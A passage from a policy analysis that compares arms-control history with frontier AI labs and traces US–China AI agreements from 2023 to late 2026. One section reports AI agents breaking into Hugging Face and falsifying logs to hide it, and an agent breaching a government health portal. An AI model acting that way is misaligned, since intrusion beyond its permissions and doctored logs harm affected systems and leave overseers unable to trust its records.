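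The American negotiator denied that the decision was based on drug-industry lobbying (Mahley (2001), in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*). An official would probably say this in any case, but Rosenberg, who strongly criticised the decision, also doubted that the companies were behind it. She thought officials had encouraged the industry's complaints and used them to hide their own policy concerns. The 2007 conference paper also gives the drug industry a minor role.

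The change of president may also help explain the U.S. rejection of the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that officials disagreed about whether the previous administration would have rejected it too. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that it probably would have. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the protocol. If she is right, the decision depended on who was president, since the companies' interests had hardly changed.

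The companies probably had more effect on the terms. The draft allowed no sampling during ordinary visits, let the host country control access, and exempted most pharmaceutical plants from declaration. Rosenberg says these provisions met the American industry's wishes, and that the US government had insisted on some of them. American officials then rejected the draft partly because it was too weak. Concessions to an industry can therefore help defeat an agreement, even when the industry has not asked for that, by giving opponents another argument.

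#### Would the protocol have succeeded anyway?

Ward (2004), deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Russia wanted to define what quantities of germs would count as legitimate, which he thinks would have sheltered an illegal programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted the protocol to abolish the informal groups that coordinate export controls. The talks worked by consensus, so any of these countries could have blocked a text.

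Ward had reason to spread the blame, but he cites formal proposals and statements. But Rissanen (2001), in *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol*, notes that more than forty delegations had welcomed the chairman's draft as a basis for finishing the negotiations. An official close to the final session told Whitehair and Brugger that only the United States did not support it. Some of the objectors may have been bargaining, and because the United States refused, they never had to show whether they would give way.

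Other countries could in principle have carried on without the United States, but Borrie says they stopped because many had misgivings about rules that left out America and its large biotechnology industry. The protocol had no trade penalty strong enough to make an outsider join. The countries demanding freer trade in biology were also among those that Western governments most suspected of cheating.

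### How frontier labs compare

Frontier labs share some features with each of these industries. The most important features to compare are whether a company has other products to sell, how a rule affects its profits, and who holds the information governments need.

| Companies | What else they could sell | Effect of the rule on profits | Who held the key information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shipbuilders** | Merchant ships | Fewer naval orders for all of them | Navies |
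| **CFC producers** | More expensive substitutes | Lost one market, created another | Outside scientists on the danger, companies on the substitutes |
| **Chemical companies** | Their existing products | Protected exports, at the cost of inspections | Companies, which tested the rules with governments |
| **Drug companies** | Their existing products | Put trade secrets at risk for no clear reward | Companies and biodefence agencies |
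| **Frontier labs under a cap on training** | Existing models and specialised systems | Postpones the products that investors are paying for | Mostly the labs, on both the danger and the cost |

A lab would be in DuPont's position if it had a safer system that customers would buy only once rules had removed cheaper, more dangerous ones. Rules on security or testing could create that situation, but a cap on capability would restrict what the labs sell. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Google and Meta could similarly rely on advertising revenue during a pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from advanced models. Nvidia is more like the shipbuilders. It sells to all the labs, so a limit on computing power would reduce its orders even if the limit treated them equally.

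DuPont could not control the evidence against its product. Scientists outside the industry measured the ozone hole, and their findings changed what the company could defend in public. By contrast, much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from models that only their makers can fully examine. If a government relies on the labs to estimate both the danger of the next model and the cost of a pause, it is in a weaker position than the American government was in 1987.

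A thief who copies a trained model once has all of it, as with a bacterial strain. AI labs therefore have the same reason as drug companies to keep inspectors away from their most valuable work, and a rule that opened every lab equally would not reassure them. But the largest data centres are more like chemical plants, because they are few and have recognisable equipment. If better algorithms let companies train dangerous models at thousands of small sites, inspectors would face the problem Mahley described in biology.

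Before governments have to settle the text of an AI treaty, trial inspections could show how much a visitor to a data centre learns. Chemical companies held trial inspections and became the best advocates of the chemical weapons treaty. During the talks on biological weapons, other countries reported twelve trial visits, and according to Rosenberg all of them concluded that companies could protect their secrets. The United States, whose companies were among the most worried, reported none. A group of American drug-industry experts designed their own trial inspections in 2004, three years after their government had abandoned the talks, according to CSIS, the Washington research institute that published their work.

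## What the United States, China and others have agreed on AI since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China signed statements of principle, promised each other a channel for reporting incidents, and said that people should control certain military decisions. Neither they nor any other government has agreed to a verified limit on developing AI, so none has yet had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres.

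| Date | Agreement or talks | United States | China | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Statement of principle |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Took part | Took part | No agreement |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed | Did not sign | Binding treaty that leaves out national defence |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | Rule on use, with no means of checking |
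| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed | Statement of principle |
| February 2026 | A Coruña principles on military AI | Refused | Refused | Voluntary rules on use |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed | Statement of principle |
| May 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Beijing | Agreed | Agreed | Promise to hold talks |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Washington | Agreed | Agreed | Dialogue and a channel for incidents |
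| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Announced a rule on military use | Spoke only of human control in general | Unwritten rule on use |

A treaty can be legally binding and still require little of the governments that sign it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew up the first legally binding treaty on AI, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have signed it. But it doesn't cover national defence, and governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies.

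### Bletchley and Geneva

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify the risks together and to write their own policies in response, but made no concessions.

Fear of the technology helps to explain why governments wanted to meet a year after the release of ChatGPT, but it did not interrupt the contest over chips. The United States had tightened its export controls on China two weeks before the summit. It tightened them again two weeks after the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024, and once more three days before the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026. China still went ahead with each agreement or meeting, and could do so because none of them required it to give up much.

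American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Scott Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the two sides expected different conversations. He writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

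This fits the balance-of-power explanation, since China was trying to reduce the American advantage and the United States to keep it. But Singer also suggests that only the American side took the extreme risks seriously at the time. If so, the talks might have failed even without the dispute over chips.

A week later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds for when a model's risks count as severe. The United States signed, but China did not. Working on thresholds was a small step from stating principles towards setting limits, and even this had less support than the Bletchley Declaration.

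### Why Washington rejected "chips for safety"

Under a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures for its AI. Washington rejected the idea in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again.

The main difficulty is that Washington couldn't take the chips back after delivering them, while Beijing could drop a safety measure after a year, or never carry it out, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The chips would also add to Chinese capability, the same problem that Atoms for Peace had.

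China also has its own reasons to make AI safe, so the United States might supply chips in return for safety measures that China would have adopted anyway. Suppose a set of these measures is worth 10 to the United States, and the advantage it would lose by supplying the chips is worth 5. If China has a 50 percent chance of adopting the measures without a deal and an 80 percent chance with one, the 30-point increase is worth only 3 to the United States. The United States should then refuse the deal, even though it values the measures twice as much as the advantage it would lose.

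There is some evidence that China would act without payment. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

Washington does accept some bargains that involve chips. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes how the two governments stepped back from their 2025 confrontation. The United States eased some of its chip controls, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. American buyers can see whether a shipment of minerals has arrived, but not whether a Chinese lab has tested a model properly. The difficulty of verification may therefore have hindered "chips for safety" as much as the balance of power did.

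### Nuclear weapons, Paris and A Coruña

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The shared danger made this easy to agree on. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, little further cooperation followed because China was trying to narrow the American lead.

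At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

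None of the three explanations fits the American refusal very well. The statement contained no limits, so signing it would not have reduced the American lead or cost any company money. Britain seems to have wanted more attention to danger. The new American administration probably disliked international rules on AI in general and wanted to make that clear. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, the administration signed an equally general declaration with China and more than eighty other countries, while still rejecting global governance of AI. No obvious change in the capability gap or in the companies' interests explains why it refused one statement and signed the other.

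Support for voluntary rules on military AI has shrunk. More than sixty countries, including the United States and China, backed a call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The principles covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about oversight as far as national security allowed.

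The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while adversaries went ahead. This fits the balance-of-power explanation. Yet nine months later an American official announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule much like one that both governments had declined to sign up to in Spain. A promise between two rivals at least restrains the opponent each is worried about, and it gives other countries no right to demand explanations. But the American refusal also followed a change of president, so domestic politics may have mattered more than this calculation.

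### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the software vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, and does not mention AI. But four days after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

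Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account in an interview with CNBC on 14 May. He said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Guo talked about developing AI for the common welfare and did not mention a protocol or terrorists.

*US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". He did not think the same discussions would be taking place if China had the same lead. In AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he attributes Beijing's interest to the American lead too, and says that the United States would take its own practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

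If Bessent is right, parity would make talks less likely. But the United States was also ahead in 2025, when the Trump administration held no AI talks with China, so the lead alone cannot explain why talks began in 2026. The lead may have made the talks possible once something else prompted them. Bessent may also have stressed it to protect himself from accusations of weakness at home.

The AI model Mythos is the most likely reason for the talks. AsiaOne reports that the model's discoveries led banks to make urgent repairs, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system. The Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix their software. This may be why a finance minister led the talks and spoke of criminals and terrorists rather than machines escaping control.

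The plan also suited the companies, since a lab loses nothing when governments help prevent the theft of its models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI were in Beijing with Trump, according to the Lithuanian news report *JAV ir Kinija diskutuoja dėl DI „saugiklių“* (Diena.lt). All three explanations are therefore consistent with the May result, but only shared danger explains its timing.

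### Washington, September 2026

During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the American state broadcaster, cites both incidents as examples of what a channel between Washington and Beijing might handle.

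After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced an AI communication channel on 25 September. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives China's version, which matches on the dialogue, the channel and the date. This meeting produced the clearest common text of the three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026.

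The two sides differed only over the name. The White House said that both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept its own term. This could cause trouble in a treaty because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. A rule on "super intelligence" might therefore cover every chatbot or no existing system.

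The incidents with OpenAI's agents probably affected what the governments agreed. In May Bessent had talked about criminals and terrorists, but the main result by September was a channel for reporting accidents, which had become a much more concrete worry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That suggests a wider interest in hotlines, so the incidents may not have been the only reason for the channel.

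Danger may have helped produce the AI safety channel agreed at the same meeting, but Trump went no further. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the channel was announced, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

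#### What the channel would need

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has said what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff.

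A phone call also does little good if the recipient doesn't believe the caller. Suppose a Chinese electricity company finds an AI agent from an American lab in its network, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 90 percent of accidents, but would falsely describe half of its attacks as accidents.

| | Chance of an attack if Washington calls | If Washington stays silent |
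|---|---|---|
| **Washington gives only its word** | 36% | 83% |
| **Washington must supply evidence, and could fake it for one attack in ten** | 10% | 90% |

A call is much more reassuring when evidence supports it, but that evidence has to come from a lab's own records, which may contain commercial or military secrets. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. The Hugging Face attack adds another problem, since agents that falsify logs can mislead people who are trying to report honestly.

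A government's silence also becomes more suspicious once a channel exists. If a lab does not notice that its agent has escaped, its government cannot report the accident, and the other government may take the silence as a sign of an attack. Requiring companies to report accidents would reduce this risk, and it would be the first part of the September deal to impose a burden on them.

#### Does the American lead help?

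Chan partly agrees with Bessent. He said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks, but called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

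The two views are compatible. Together, they suggest that a president who feels safely ahead can risk starting talks, which may get as far as a hotline, but that deeper agreements fail because a rival that hopes to catch up will not accept terms that keep it behind.

Chinese commentators made the opposite argument to Bessent's. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, and they pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. So people on each side thought the other was talking out of weakness. Such beliefs matter little for an agreement like a hotline but could prevent one that requires large concessions, because in Stafford and Trager's model two rivals who disagree about the gap between them may both refuse terms that would suit them.

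### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said the next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. In May, Singer had proposed starting with testing, but within clear limits, so that neither side would explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the risks.

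On 17 November, the day after the new American chip rules came out, Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

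That day Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, back in Washington, he told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

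The two statements are consistent, because Trump opposed rules written by many countries but accepted the idea of writing rules with Xi. Accepting the idea of "joint guardrails" was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ notes that growing technology outages in the United States had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The American lead had not obviously changed in two months, so danger explains the shift better than the balance of power does. But nobody has defined the guardrails, so only the wording has changed so far.

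#### The rule on military decisions

Bessent gave more detail on 20 November, but he described it in two ways. In one version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover every target that an AI system selects, while an army could satisfy the second by having one person sign off on the operation.

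If the rule only requires a commander to approve an operation as a whole, approving one with a thousand drone strikes would take a few minutes. If someone must spend two minutes on each strike, an officer working alone would need more than 33 hours. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same uncertainty and notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned human control but no particular limits on military systems.

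The Shenzhen rule covers many more decisions than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is weaker in one way, because only the American side has described it, whereas both governments published the nuclear statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be hard, since a satellite can photograph a drone but can't show whether a person approved its target.

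| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | No mention of AI in the fact sheet; Bessent announced a protocol to keep models from criminals and terrorists | The two governments will hold talks on AI |
| **Washington, September** | A dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and a new name for AI | The same dialogue and channel, without adopting the new name |
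| **Shenzhen, November** | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in major military operations | Closer coordination on safety, with AI under human control |

The accounts differ most on commitments that would restrict what the two countries can do. Each government may be telling its public what people there want to hear, or the presidents may have agreed on a general idea that Bessent made sound more definite than it was.

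### Chinese reasons for talking and for holding back

Chinese officials describe AI as a shared danger at least as readily as American officials do. In Washington, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. After the visit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

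An analysis published by Tsinghua University in Beijing gives more specific reasons for the United States and China to keep talking about safety however hard they compete. When major powers distrust each other deeply, one could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. AI might also let small groups, or even individuals, acquire biological capabilities that once only advanced state laboratories had. According to the analysis, neither country gains from these outcomes. These reasons support hotlines and the protection of models, but they do not require China to stop trying to catch up.

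China complains that the United States talks about common risks while withholding chips. After Global Times raised the chip rules of 16 November, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told the paper that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. The commentators in Asia Times had predicted before the September summit that Washington would tighten its controls further, and it did so within two months. People who already suspected that the talks were meant to hold China back would have taken this as confirmation.

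A cap on training could arouse the same suspicion, in Washington as well as Beijing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 20. Washington would have reason to see a cap of 50 as a trap, because it would hold back only the Americans and China could catch up to it. A cap of 10 would hold back both countries, but Beijing would have reason to distrust it, because American companies could go on using the large models they had already trained and China could no longer build their equals. Retiring those models would meet Beijing's objection, but the United States would give up the lead that Bessent says makes talks possible.

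Some Chinese scholars want to settle practical arrangements before attempting anything larger. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says the test is whether the two governments can move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when officials can handle disputes without their presidents. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the strategic competition would be hard to change, and that the two countries should not let domestic politics dictate their relations.

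### Did company appeals lead to the talks?

If the companies had brought about the talks, their appeals for restraint should have come before the governments' decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces what Mythos Preview has found |
| 14 May | Bessent announces talks with China |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Reuters reports plans for AI talks in September |
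| September, before Xi's visit | Heads of several labs call for slower progress; OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules |
| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the channel |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens chip controls |
| 20 November | Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" |

The United States and China decided to hold talks roughly four months before the labs' appeals. They were preparing even the September round by 21 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The appeals may have encouraged Trump to accept guardrails in November, but the outages and his party's midterm losses may have done so too.

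Companies could also have influenced the talks in private. In May Bessent said that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and called them "very good partners". The 2026 deals do not require any lab to slow down. They mainly cover theft, accidents and testing, on which labs and governments largely agree. This fits the industry explanation, but it also fits the view that Washington was protecting its lead.

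September offers a better way to tell the two explanations apart, because the heads of several leading labs had by then asked for slower progress. A government that simply followed their wishes would have been more open to a limit, but Trump refused to slow AI development and cited American leadership. This is fairly strong evidence that the labs' public position was not what kept the United States from accepting a limit, although not every company had joined the appeal, and some lab heads may have been less keen on restraint in private.

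Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States wants to narrow the summit's agenda to its own economic priorities, according to the Romanian news report *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (Cotidianul, 2026). Any new AI agreement is therefore more likely to come from a separate meeting between the two presidents than from the G20 as a whole.
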